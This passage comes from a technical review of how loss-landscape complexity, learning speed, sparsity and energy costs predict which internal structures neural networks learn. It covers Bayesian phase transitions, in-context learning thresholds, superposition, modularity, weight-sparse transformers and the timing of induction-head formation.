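| 5,000 | 50.0 | 85.2 | about $2 \times 10^{15}$ to 1 for A |
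| 9,000 | 90.0 | 91.0 | about 3 to 1 for A |
| 9,118 | 91.2 | 91.2 | even |
| 9,500 | 95.0 | 91.6 | about 30 to 1 for B |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 92.1 | about 2,700 to 1 for B |

B overtakes A at about 9,100 samples, and within another thousand A has almost no probability left. Evidence that builds up gradually can therefore suddenly change which solution dominates, even without the multiplying parts that cause a plateau in gradient descent.

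The crossing point in the table is approximate because the formula leaves out smaller terms, including the prior probability of each region. If those terms favoured A by 10 nats, the crossing would come about 1,100 samples later. A forecast also requires knowing both solutions, their losses and their coefficients in advance.

### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead let the weights wander around $w^*$ and record how much the loss rises on average:

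$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\ln n}\left(\overline{L_n(w)} - L_n(w^*)\right)$$

Each sampling step moves the weights slightly down the gradient computed on a small batch, adds random noise, and pulls them back towards $w^*$. If the weights can move in many directions without raising the loss much, the noise has little effect on the loss and the estimate is low. With $n = 10{,}000$, an average rise in loss of 0.02 gives an estimate of about 22.

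The estimates were accurate for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where theory gives the true value. The true value is unknown for transformers. The method also assumes that $w^*$ is a minimum, which a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) acknowledge both problems in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. They trust the estimates to rank components correctly but not to give exact values. This seriously limits forecasting, because the crossing point in the worked example depends on the actual difference between two coefficients.

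### Stages in small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the coefficient throughout training. One of their models was a two-layer attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided its training into stages at the points where the coefficient briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the model during each stage.

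| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learned which token tends to follow each token |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common longer sequences and began to use position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads developed |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

During the second stage, the heads that later formed the induction circuit had begun to read from and write to shared directions before their attention patterns changed noticeably. Training with other seeds gave similar stages.

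The other model had about 50,000 parameters and learned to do linear regression on examples in its context. It first learned the best prediction that ignores the context, then learned to use the context. For most of the rest of training, it improved on typical inputs while getting worse on unusually large ones.

This method doesn't require researchers to know the mechanism beforehand, whereas Nanda and colleagues could calculate restricted loss only after working out the Fourier circuit. But the coefficient shows only that something has changed, and researchers still have to find out what. Hoogland and colleagues found the stage boundaries first and then searched for matching changes, so their study doesn't test a forecast. They also leave open whether changes in degeneracy cause changes in structure. Later work on susceptibilities (how a model's components respond to changes in the data)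 and patterning (choosing data to produce a desired structure) addresses this question.

Some of the results are hard to fit into the theory. In the worked example, the learner moves to a solution with a higher coefficient, but the language model's coefficient fell while previous-token heads were developing. The regression model's coefficient also fell for long stretches. During those stretches, many of the weights that rescale its activations went to zero, which would make the output insensitive to other weights and may explain part of the fall. A lower coefficient at the same loss reduces the free energy, so these falls don't contradict the formula. Hoogland and colleagues still consider a full explanation an open problem.

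Wang and colleagues applied the method to individual attention heads in the same kind of two-layer model, letting only one head's weights vary while keeping the others fixed. The heads' coefficients followed similar curves at first and then diverged. When the researchers grouped the curves by shape alone, the groups matched the heads' functions. In the second layer, induction heads ended with lower coefficients than heads that had memorised common token sequences. Among the memorising heads, those that had memorised more had higher coefficients. This agrees with the intuition that a general copying rule takes less information to specify than a long list of sequences.

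They also compared two induction heads that had almost the same coefficient on ordinary text. One had a clearly higher coefficient on code, so they predicted that it had specialised in patterns common in code. They disabled each head in turn and looked at which of the model's predictions suffered most. For the head with the higher coefficient on code, these tended to involve punctuation and special characters. This result concerns what an existing head does, not which heads will form. Low complexity doesn't determine the order of formation either, because the model learned common sequences before it formed induction heads.

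### From Bayesian inference to gradient descent

A Bayesian learner compares all regions of weight space at once and can move all its probability to a distant region as soon as that region has the lowest free energy, but gradient descent follows a single path and may never reach it. The meaning of $n$ also changes. In the formula, $n$ is the number of independent samples, while a network trains in steps on batches and may see the same example many times.

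Hoogland and colleagues call the connection an analogy. A 2023 study by Chen and colleagues gives one reason to take it seriously. They trained small autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct their input) and found that both Bayesian inference and gradient descent switched rapidly between ways of encoding the input, and that the estimated coefficient changed suddenly when they did.

The optimiser's settings also affect which of several solutions that fit equally well a network learns. The free energy formula does not include these settings, so it alone cannot predict their effect. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all produced simpler networks, with lower coefficients and better test accuracy, even though most runs reached a training loss near zero.

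### The task-diversity threshold

The most detailed predictions based on complexity concern in-context learning in transformers trained on a mixture of tasks. In *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression* (2023), Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on mixtures of linear regression tasks. When the mixture contained few tasks, the model behaved as if every new problem came from a task it had seen in training. Above a critical number of tasks, it behaved like ridge regression, which also works on tasks not seen in training. This change is puzzling because memorising the training tasks would have given a lower training loss.

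Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) proposed in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* that models learn the general solution because it is simpler. They studied a classification task based on Nguyen and Reddy's, a regression task, and a task they called balls and urns. In balls and urns, each training sequence is a series of draws from one of $D$ urns, and the model must predict the next ball.

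The memorising predictor calculates which training urn the balls probably came from, then predicts from that urn's contents. The generalising predictor counts the balls drawn of each colour, adds one to each count, and predicts in proportion to the totals. Suppose there are two training urns, one with 50% red balls and the other with 10%, and the first three balls are red. The memorising predictor assigns almost all the probability to the first urn, so it gives the next ball about a 50% chance of being red. The generalising predictor has counts of 4 and 1, so it gives 80%. The memorising predictor's answer is better if the balls came from a training urn, but the generalising predictor's may be better if they came from a new urn with mostly red balls.

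Wurgaft and colleagues describe a transformer after $N$ training steps as a weighted average of these two predictors. The weight on memorising is $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$, with

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}.$$

Here $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. The exponent $1-\alpha$ reflects the fact that a network learns less from each step than an ideal learner would. The last term is the memorising predictor's extra complexity, which is shorthand for

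$$\Delta K(D)^{\beta} = \ln 2\,\left(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\right).$$

$K_M$ and $K_G$ are the Kolmogorov complexities of the two predictors, meaning the lengths of the shortest programs that carry them out. These can't be computed exactly, so the researchers compressed each predictor's code and data and used the size of the smallest file as an estimate. The memorising predictor stores a table of every training task, so its file grows with $D$. The predictors get equal weight when the two terms in $\eta$ are equal, and one gets 95% of the weight when the terms differ by 3.

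Early in training the complexity term dominates and the model generalises. The fit term grows with each step, so the model later shifts towards memorising. This shift is the loss of in-context learning that Aaditya Singh and colleagues observed in 2023. With more tasks the complexity term is larger, so the shift comes later. The threshold of Raventós and colleagues would then reflect how far training had progressed rather than a permanent boundary. Wurgaft and colleagues found that above the threshold a transformer gets closer to both solutions, and to the memorising one faster, whereas Raventós and colleagues had claimed that it gets closer only to the generalising one.

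### How well the formula predicts behaviour

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula's three free constants, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, to the outputs of transformers trained on between 4 and 4,096 tasks. They used 80% of the combinations of training time and number of tasks for fitting and the rest for testing. They repeated this for 72 versions of the experiment, which differed in context length, task size and network width, with 11 training runs per version. On average, the formula accounted for 97% of the variance in the regression models' outputs. Agreement was 0.92 in classification, and the rank correlation was 0.97 in balls and urns. The weight the formula gives to memorising also correlated at 0.98 or above with a separate measure of how close the transformer was to each predictor.

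This is a very good description of a large set of runs from few constants. However, the test combinations came from the same grids as the fitted ones, so they mainly show that the formula can fill gaps. A harder test is the time at which memorising overtakes generalising, which follows from setting $\eta$ to zero:

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\Delta K(D)^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

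If $\alpha$ were 0.5, for example, doubling the fraction in brackets would make the switch take four times as long. The formula therefore predicts that the switching time grows faster than the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues trained models on 256 tasks for 2 million steps and on 512 tasks for 10 million. The observed switching times also grew faster than the number of tasks, but the last two deviated from the predicted curve because the models moved towards memorising more slowly than expected.

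They also had to shrink the learning rate gradually in this experiment. With a constant learning rate, the models stopped partway to memorising, which is inconsistent with the formula. In regression, shrinking the rate brought the model closer to the predicted path after a warmup of 500 steps, but not after one of 5,000. A Bayesian learner has no learning rate, so the theory gives no basis for choosing a schedule.

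Networks with wider feedforward layers (which process each position separately) memorised more, and the fitted $\beta$ fell exponentially as width increased. The researchers interpret this as larger models penalising complexity less. Because $\beta$ was refitted at each width, the formula describes the effect of width but did not predict it. A prediction would require extending the exponential trend to a new width before training a network of that width.

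The measure of complexity also needed an adjustment after the fact. In three classification settings, the compressed programs for memorising a few items and for copying a label from the context were about the same length, but the transformers strongly preferred to memorise when there were few tasks. A copying operation can be short in a programming language and still be hard for a network to build. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the length of the generalising predictor's code by five in those settings, which improved the fit. They disclose the adjustment and list the simple link they assume between program length and difficulty for a transformer as a crucial limitation.

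The local learning coefficient would avoid this problem, because it measures complexity in the network's own weights. Wurgaft and colleagues report that Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used singular learning theory to explain the same regression results and derived a similar formula for the odds. But the coefficient is defined for a particular set of weights, so they could not calculate it for an idealised predictor, and their analysis stayed qualitative. Program length may not match what is simple for a transformer, but it can be calculated before training, whereas the local learning coefficient has to be estimated from weights that already exist.

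Finally, the formula can't predict when the generalising solution first forms. At $N = 0$ there is no evidence for memorising, so the formula puts most of the weight on generalising, although an untrained network can't do either. Wurgaft and colleagues apply it only after the transformer's outputs are close to some mixture of the two predictors, and they chose the cut-off for closeness by a rule of thumb.

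### Inside the network: Markov chains

A formula for behaviour doesn't identify the mechanism that produces it, and Wurgaft and colleagues say they did not try to explain the mechanism. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) looked inside networks trained on a similar problem. Each training sequence came from one of $K$ ten-state Markov chains, random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. A two-layer transformer had to predict the next state, and it could memorise the chains or estimate the probabilities from the sequence it was given.

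All the networks began by predicting from how often each state had occurred, ignoring the order. What came next depended on the number of chains:

| Number of chains | What the network did next |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Memorised the chains |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Formed an induction head and generalised, then memorised the chains |
| Above about 7,000 | Formed an induction head and kept generalising |

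The upper boundary is an extrapolation. Gibson and colleagues measured how long the network generalised before memorising. This time rose steeply with the number of chains and appeared to approach infinity near 7,000 chains. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains the network had memorised, put the boundary at about 5,000.

They then removed connections one at a time to find the circuit behind each strategy. The network generalised using an induction head that averages over every earlier occurrence of the current state. It memorised using a different circuit, which they call a task recognition head. The first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states, the second attention layer averages these encodings into one vector, and the last feedforward layer uses this vector and the current state to make the prediction. When they took the vector from a sequence generated by one chain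 and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence from another chain, the network predicted according to the first chain. This is good causal evidence that later layers use the vector to identify which chain is in use.

The task recognition head can also generalise. In a simplified network with no induction head, it learned to recover the transition probabilities from the averaged vector, provided that the vector was large enough and there were enough chains. Two networks can therefore both match the generalising predictor while using different mechanisms. A formula fitted to their outputs would not distinguish them, so predicting that a network will generalise is not enough to predict that an induction head will form.

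### Complexity or learning speed

Accounts based on complexity and on learning speed often lead to the same predictions. Like the complexity account, Nguyen and Reddy's theory of differential learning kinetics predicts that more training items favour generalising, because memorising them takes longer. Both accounts allow a network to generalise first and memorise later. They also share an author, Gautam Reddy, who co-wrote the Markov-chain study as well.

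An experiment can separate the two explanations by changing how fast a circuit learns while keeping the network's possible functions, their losses and their complexities the same. Gibson and colleagues did this by weakening the gradient on the first layer's attention to the previous state, which the induction head needs early. The lower boundary roughly doubled, so networks memorised at numbers of chains where they would otherwise have generalised. Complexity does not explain this shift, but it would be expected if the two circuits were in a race.

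In another experiment, they told the network which chain each sequence came from, and the boundary rose by a factor of ten. They attribute the rise to faster memorisation. This result is weaker evidence against complexity, though, because the network no longer has to work out which chain it is seeing, so the memorising solution is simpler as well as faster to learn.

Variation between seeds also points to a race at this boundary. Gibson and colleagues trained networks from 64 seeds on 94 chains, and most either formed an induction head fairly early or never formed one. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues predicts the same mixture of strategies for all networks with the same number of tasks and training time, so it does not explain why some seeds form an induction head and others don't.

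Learning speed can also explain when the induction head forms. Gibson and colleagues reduced the network to a few quantities and found that two weak statistical biases in the data push it towards the induction head from the start, so formation doesn't depend on a rare chance event. With standard next-token training, the predicted formation time is proportional to $N/(\ln N)^2$, where $N$ is now the sequence length. Doubling the length from 1,024 to 2,048 should therefore multiply the formation time by about 1.65, compared with 2 in Nguyen and Reddy's task and 4 in that of Muşat and colleagues. The prediction held under plain gradient descent, but more sophisticated optimisers and position encodings introduced effects that the theory leaves out.

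Gibson and colleagues attribute the upper boundary mainly to the last feedforward layer's limited ability to turn the averaged vector into the right probabilities, a limit that neither a race nor program length fully captures. In their simplified model, removing one hidden layer from this part lowered the boundary by a factor of ten. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the network always ends up memorising if an ideal memorising predictor would have a lower loss, though this can take extremely long when the difference in loss is small. But more training won't help if the network lacks the capacity to carry out the ideal predictor.

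Grokking is also hard to explain by complexity alone. If the general rule is simpler than the memorised solution and fits the training data equally well, it should have been more probable from the beginning. The network learns it second only if the rule is also slower to learn. Complexity may still explain why the network ends up with the rule, just as parameter cost does.

The slowed-gradient experiment covers only one kind of task. Wurgaft and colleagues expect their formula could be extended to the Markov-chain problem by adding more predictors, but nobody appears to have tested such an extension against the boundary shift. Repeating the intervention in their own regression and urn tasks would be a direct test. If slowing the generalising circuit moved the boundary there too, the fitted constants would partly reflect learning speed.

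## Sparsity, wiring and energy costs

In some experiments, the experimenter limits the number of dimensions, or penalises connections or activity, and so doesn't have to choose a separate measure of complexity. The experimenter can then work out before training which internal arrangement uses the least of the restricted resource.

### Two features in one dimension

A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in German", that a network can represent as a direction in its activations. Networks often seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which forces the directions to overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this superposition. Their toy model compresses $n$ features into $m$ dimensions and then tries to recover them:

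$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction for one feature, and the loss is the squared error of the recovered values.

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Suppose each feature is independently active with probability $p$. An active feature takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and an inactive feature is 0.

One option is to keep the first feature and drop the second. The network recovers the first perfectly, and its best constant output for the second is the mean, $p/2$. The expected squared error is the second feature's variance, $p/3 - p^2/4$.

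The other option is to store the features in opposite directions, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. The ReLU passes positive values of $h$ to the first output and negative values, with the sign flipped, to the second. If only one feature is active, the network recovers it perfectly. If both are active, with values 0.7 and 0.2, then $h = 0.5$ and the network outputs 0.5 and 0, so both outputs are wrong by 0.2, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller value averages $1/6$, so the squared errors of the two outputs add up to $1/3$ on average. Both features are active with probability $p^2$, so the expected error is $p^2/3$.

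| Probability of being active | Opposed storage | Keep one feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.213 | 0.107 |
| 4/7 (about 0.57) | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0.3 | 0.030 | 0.078 |
| 0.05 | 0.0008 | 0.0160 |

Opposed storage gives a lower error than dropping a feature when $p < 4/7$. Its errors occur only when both features are active at once, so they shrink with $p^2$, while the error from dropping a feature shrinks only with $p$.

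This boundary compares two fixed layouts, but a trained network can also adjust its biases and the lengths of its directions. If both directions shrink to a length of about 0.71 and both biases rise to $p/2$, then at every value of $p$ opposed storage does at least as well as keeping one feature. A fully optimised network therefore need not switch at exactly $4/7$.

The same arithmetic works for features of unequal importance. If errors on the second feature count only $I$ times as much as errors on the first, with $I$ at most 1, opposed storage beats dropping the second feature when

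$$p < \frac{4I}{2 + 5I}.$$

A feature a tenth as important as its rival should share the dimension only if $p$ is below 0.16.

Elhage and colleagues mapped these boundaries by experiment. They varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the probability of a feature being active from 1 down to 0.01, and trained ten networks at each combination. The phase diagram has three regions, where the network either doesn't store the second feature, gives it the whole dimension, or stores both features in opposite directions. The boundaries were sharp, as they were in a second diagram calculated from the losses of the fixed layouts.

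### Thousands of features

*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) extended the calculation to networks with 10,000 equally important features. Even when the features were also equally frequent, narrow networks split them into a group whose directions had appreciable length and a group whose directions had almost no length. Wider networks represented more of the features, until at a critical width they represented all of them.

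Their approximate theory compares two costs for each feature. The cost of leaving it out is the same $p/3 - p^2/4$ as in the small case, if active values are uniform between 0 and 1. The cost of including it comes from interference, which falls as the network gets wider. The two become comparable at a width of about

$$m^* \sim \bar{E}\,\ln\frac{n}{\bar{E}},$$

where $\bar{E}$ is the average number of features active at once. With 10,000 features, raising $\bar{E}$ from 50 to 100 should multiply the critical width by about 1.7. The trained networks followed this scaling.

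When all the features are identical, the theory predicts how many the network will represent but not which ones. When some are more frequent than others, the network is more likely to represent the frequent ones.

### Stages during training

Training doesn't always find the arrangement of features with the lowest loss. Elhage and colleagues report that gradient descent doesn't easily move a model from one geometric arrangement of features to another, and they often had to train a model several times and keep the run with the lowest loss.

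Chen, Lau and colleagues studied this in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), using the small autoencoders mentioned earlier, which had six features, two dimensions and only one feature active at a time. Each feature's direction can be drawn as an arrow on a page. They proved that several arrangements with the arrows at the corners of a regular polygon are critical points, where the gradient is zero and training slows down.

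Most of the illustrated runs began near a square arrangement, chosen so that the network would pass through several stages. At each sudden switch, the network moved from one critical point to the next, the loss fell, and the estimated local learning coefficient rose. In one sequence, the network moved between two versions of the square and then formed a pentagon, which gave a fifth feature its own direction.

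They could also calculate the coefficients exactly for some polygons, which is rarely possible in neural networks. The pentagon has a coefficient of 7 and a loss of 0.0687, and the hexagon has a coefficient of 8.5 and a loss of 0.0482. The free energy formula predicts that a Bayesian learner will switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 samples. In their sampling experiments, the switch came between 600 and 700. The loss and complexity terms alone would have predicted a switch near 445, so the smaller terms that are often omitted from the formula were important.

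This is one of the most precise successful predictions in the literature, but it concerns Bayesian learning. Chen and colleagues never saw gradient descent move from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the hexagon has the lower loss. They suggest the move may be possible but very unlikely at any one step.

### Connection costs and modules

The networks above are constrained by limited space. Other experiments penalise connections to see whether the network divides into modules, which are groups of units with many connections inside the group and few to units outside it.

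In *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved networks in simulation instead of training them by gradient descent. The networks had to recognise patterns on the left and right halves of a small artificial retina and combine the two answers. Selection for performance alone usually produced networks with little modularity. When selection also favoured fewer connections, the networks became much more modular, often with a separate module for each half, and they adapted faster to new tasks. The task had two separable parts, so connections between the halves were mostly unnecessary. Penalising connections would be less likely to produce modules in a task that can't be divided.

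In *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links between structural and functional neuroscience findings*, Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023) gave each unit of a recurrent network (one that feeds its activity back into itself) a position in three-dimensional space and penalised long connections more heavily than short ones. The trained networks were modular, and units with similar functions ended up near each other, but individual units still responded to mixtures of task variables. A wiring penalty can therefore divide a network into modules without making each unit specialise.

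### When energy costs make units specialise

In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) derived the exact condition under which each unit in a network specialises in a single variable. Their model is a linear network that encodes several variables, called sources, and must reconstruct them perfectly. Unit activity can't be negative, and the network minimises its average squared activity plus a penalty on its weights.

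For example, suppose two uncorrelated sources each range from $-1$ to 1 with a mean of zero. A unit that encodes one source needs a bias of 1 to keep its activity from going negative. Each bias adds its square to the activity energy, so two such units add $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$. A unit that encodes the sum of the sources needs a bias large enough to offset the lowest sum in the data. If both sources can be $-1$ at once, that bias is 2 and adds 4, so separate units use less energy. If the two are never low together and the lowest sum is $-1.2$, the bias adds only 1.44, so the mixed unit uses less. The rest of the activity energy is equal in this example, so the two options use the same energy when the lowest sum is $-\sqrt{2}$, or about $-1.41$.

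For any number of sources, let $\bar{s}_j$ be source $j$ minus its mean, with its sign chosen so that it extends no further below zero than above. All units specialise in the cheapest network if and only if

$$\left(\min_i \sum_j w_j \bar{s}_j^{(i)}\right)^2 + \sum_{j \neq k} w_j w_k \langle \bar{s}_j \bar{s}_k\rangle \;>\; \sum_j \left(w_j \min_i \bar{s}_j^{(i)}\right)^2$$

for every set of weights $w$ that mixes at least two sources. Here $i$ runs over the data points and the angle brackets denote an average. The first term is the bias cost of a mixed unit, the second accounts for correlations, and the right-hand side is the bias cost of separate units. The strength of the weight penalty does not appear.

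In the two-source example, the condition can be checked on a plot of the data points with the two sources as axes. The units specialise if the tightest convex outline around the points encloses the circle of radius 1. Trimming the corners of a square of data therefore doesn't affect specialisation until a cut reaches the circle.

An earlier theory by Whittington and colleagues (2023) showed that units specialise when the sources are statistically independent. The newer condition is weaker, because units can also specialise when sources are correlated, as long as the sources' extreme values occur in every combination. An experimenter can test this by changing the data. Removing some of those combinations should cause more mixing than adding correlations that leave them all in place.

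Dorrell and colleagues confirmed the linear theory with a dataset in which removing a single point switched the lowest-energy network from specialised to mixed. They then tested the theory's qualitative prediction in nonlinear networks. In one task, a network with ReLU units and penalties on activity and weights saw an image with one lit pixel. It had to report which region the pixel was in ("where") and its position within that region ("what"). Different hidden units encoded the two answers when the answers were independent. Removing corners from the answers' joint distribution caused more mixing than adding correlations that created the same amount of statistical dependence.

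They applied the same idea to two seemingly conflicting studies of grid cells, neurons that encode an animal's position. In one study, where rewards could appear anywhere at least some of the time, the cells kept a pure code for position. In the other, where rewards appeared only at fixed places, the cells also became sensitive to reward. Recurrent networks trained on a mixture of rooms behaved similarly. Their units stayed specialised as the share of rooms with fixed rewards rose, and became mixed only when every room had fixed rewards.

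The theory relies on extreme values partly because it requires perfect reconstruction, so the network has to encode even very rare data points. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, the network ignored the rarest points. A forecast for a realistic network would therefore need a threshold for how rare a combination can be before the network ignores it.

### Transformers with almost no connections

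In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI applied a wiring limit to language models by training transformers on Python code with most weights held at zero. They started with a dense model. After each optimiser step, they kept only the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also set a milder limit on activations, allowing about one in four to be nonzero.

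To measure the effect on circuits, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could perform it to a fixed standard while every other component was held at its average activity. Circuits in the sparse models had roughly 16 times fewer connections than circuits in dense models with a similar loss on the training text. Removing a circuit's components from the full model badly damaged performance on that circuit's task.

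Part of this 16-fold difference may come from the way Gao and colleagues counted. They counted each nonzero weight as a connection, so a circuit in the dense model will almost automatically have more connections than one with the same number of components in the sparse model. The individual circuits are better evidence of simple organisation. The circuit for closing strings has 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quote, another detects which kind it is, and an attention head uses the first neuron to find the quote and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

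Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a high average indicates a nested list. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the full model did fail on such lists. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The wiring limit therefore appears to have made the strategy easier to read while leaving at least some of it unchanged, although a shared mistake doesn't prove that the circuits are the same.

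Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of comparable ability. At a fixed total number of parameters, making a model sparser produced smaller circuits but a higher loss. Making it wider with the same number of nonzero weights reduced both circuit size and loss. Gao and colleagues found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. In harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several components that also had other functions.

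A July 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights instead of whole circuits. It tested one of these coding models, a matched sparse and dense pair trained on simple stories, and a dense 70-million-parameter Pythia model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, but this was not true of the dense models.

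### Without a stated cost

Ordinary training doesn't usually limit the number of connections or penalise activity, so these results carry over to different degrees. The case is strongest for superposition, which arises in the toy model without a special penalty. It requires only limited width and rarely active features, and language models plausibly have both. But nobody has a list of a language model's features with their frequencies and importance, so researchers can't calculate where its boundaries lie.

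The theory of specialised units is harder to apply to standard training. Dorrell and colleagues point out that ReLU units and weight decay are common counterparts of non-negative activity and the weight penalty. But in their derivation, only the activity penalty determines whether units are specialised or mixed, and standard training has no such term. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect weight decay alone to produce specialised units. When the researchers removed the constraints in the what-and-where task, the hidden units did not separate the two answers.

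Explicit constraints on activity and connections may also affect when a network generalises. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, added seven brain-inspired mechanisms to small networks that grok. Regulating how active each neuron was helped most, followed by making the connections sparser. Because Leon added these mechanisms deliberately, the results don't show that the same pressures operate in ordinary training.

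### Polysemantic neurons by chance

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. One explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a network has too few neurons for its features and lowers its loss by having features share them. Elhage and colleagues tested a version of the toy model with ten features and five ReLU neurons. Each neuron responded to a single feature when features were active at least half the time, but every neuron was polysemantic when features were active 5 to 8% of the time.

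Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) proposed another explanation in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* Their model has enough neurons for every feature to have its own. A penalty on activity, or noise in the neurons, pushes each feature to concentrate on a single neuron, usually one that already responded strongly to it at initialisation. Because the initial weights are random, two features sometimes end up on the same neuron. If their weights have opposite signs, the output ReLU removes the interference whenever only one of them is active, so training puts little pressure on them to separate.

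The expected number of these collisions follows from simple probability. With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, there are about $n^2/2$ pairs of features, and each pair lands on the same neuron with probability $1/m$. Half of those pairs have opposite signs, which leaves about

$$\frac{n^2}{4m}$$

lasting collisions. With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, one would expect two or three, even though 900 neurons are unnecessary.

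The two explanations can both be true, but they predict different results in wider networks. If neurons are shared only because there are too few, sharing should stop being useful once every feature can have its own neuron. If sharing comes from chance, doubling the number of neurons should only halve the number of collisions, and eliminating them would take many more than $n^2/4$ neurons. A more direct test is to move one of two colliding features to an unused neuron and continue training. If the collision was an accident, the loss should barely change, but if neurons were scarce, there would be no unused neuron to move it to.

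Comparing training runs with different random seeds could also help distinguish the two explanations. Elhage and colleagues found that correlations between features strongly influence which ones are paired, and that features that never occur together tend to take opposite directions. If pairs instead form by chance collisions, they should differ from run to run. The comparison requires features with known correlations, because if all features are independent and equally important, both explanations leave the pairing to chance.

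The same question applies to the concepts that remained spread out in the weight-sparse transformers. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful to a model, or that their models were too narrow. Their experiments don't rule out a third possibility, chance at initialisation.

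## Predicting when induction heads form

Most timing formulas so far come from small artificial tasks, but Aoyama and colleagues fitted one for induction heads to language models trained on ordinary text. It uses only two settings, which engineers choose before training. The first version appeared in November 2025, and they have since revised it.

### The timing law

The settings are the batch size $B$ and the context size $C$ (the number of tokens in each sequence). Aoyama and colleagues trained models with 2, 12 and 24 layers (50 to 350 million parameters) on a billion tokens of English web text. In the smallest models, they varied the batch size from 4 to 512 and the context size from 4 to 2,048, one at a time. They dated the formation of induction heads to the point when the highest prefix-matching score of any head began to rise.

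Induction heads formed after fewer updates with larger batches, but ended up weaker. They also formed after fewer updates with longer contexts, and the score rose more steeply. Longer passages contain more repeated pairs of tokens, but at a fixed context of 64 tokens, more repetition made the rise steeper without making it start earlier. The researchers therefore attribute the earlier start to the amount of text in each update.

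They then fitted a law to 35 models, 29 of their own and six from the Pythia series, leaving out contexts of 16 tokens or fewer because no induction heads formed there. The number of updates before formation is

$$U \approx \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

Model size made no detectable difference between 50 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

For a context of 1,024 tokens, $e^{13.26}$ is about 574,000 and $C^{0.62}$ is about 74, so $U$ is roughly $7{,}800/B^{0.37}$. A batch size of 16 gives about 2,800 updates of $16 \times 1{,}024$ tokens each, so formation begins after about 46 million tokens. A batch size of 512 gives only about 780 updates, but these use about 410 million tokens.

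A larger batch reduces the number of updates needed but increases the number of tokens. Averaging over more text makes the gradient less noisy, but each additional sequence helps less than the one before. Under the law, doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by 23%. Since each update uses twice as many tokens, the total number of tokens rises by 55%.

### Checking the fit

Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed formation points, calculated on the same 35 models they used to fit the law. They also fitted the law five times, each time to 28 of the models, and predicted the other seven. On these held-out models $R^2$ ranged from 0.77 to 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. That is still good, but the six Pythia models all have the same batch and context sizes, so a held-out Pythia model usually had near-copies among the fitted ones. Leaving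 out all six would be a harder test.

Measuring formation in tokens can also inflate the correlation. The first version of the paper reported a correlation of 0.98 between predicted and observed token counts. Both counts are a number of updates multiplied by $BC$, so they would rise together across settings even if the number of updates were poorly predicted.

The repeated runs with three seeds show where the law misses. These six settings are among those used in the fit:

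| Batch size | Context size | Updates from the law | Measured updates | Measured tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 130 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 430 million |

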